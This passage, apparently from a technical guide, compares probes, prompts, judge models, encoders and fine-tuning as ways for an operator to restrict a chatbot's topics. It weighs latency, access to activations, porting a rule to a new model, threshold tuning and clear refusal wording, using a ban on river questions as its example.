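| Judge that reads the answer | Up to the cost of a second model | Text | Edit the judge's instructions | The operator's wording, possibly after part of an answer |

Delay matters most in a live chat. A probe on the prompt can trigger a refusal before the first word appears, which saves the compute needed to generate the answer. With a judge, the system has to hold the answer back until it is finished, or check it in pieces and risk withdrawing text that the user has started to read. However, a judge can catch an answer about Egypt that turns to the Nile, which a probe on the prompt could miss.

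Access to a model's activations often determines which method an operator can use. An operator who uses a model through a company's interface usually gets only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues could measure GPT-4o's confidence through such an interface, but they had to switch to Gemma, whose weights are public, to steer confidence. An operator without access to activations can still use a prompt or a judge, or put a separate text encoder in front of the model. The encoder may be enough for a subject with a distinctive vocabulary.

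The methods also differ in how much work it takes to move a rule to a new model. The operator can reuse a prompt or a judge's instructions unchanged, but should test them again. The operator usually has to refit a probe and reset its threshold, because the new model arranges its hidden states differently. This could take minutes if the labelled queries are still on file. Fine-tuning requires another training run and a check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities.

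Small adjustments are easier with a probe than with a prompt. If too many users complain about refused ocean questions, the operator can raise the threshold and calculate from stored scores how many river questions would then get through. With a prompt, the operator has to reword the instruction and run the tests again, and a small wording change can have a large effect. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, an instruction to abstain below a given confidence worked in GPT-4o but rarely made Gemma abstain. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%.

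The clearest refusal names the barred subject. For example, a fixed message can say that the chatbot doesn't answer questions about rivers and suggest somewhere else to ask. A message meant for low confidence, such as "I'm not sure", would mislead the user, who might waste time rephrasing a question that the chatbot will never answer.
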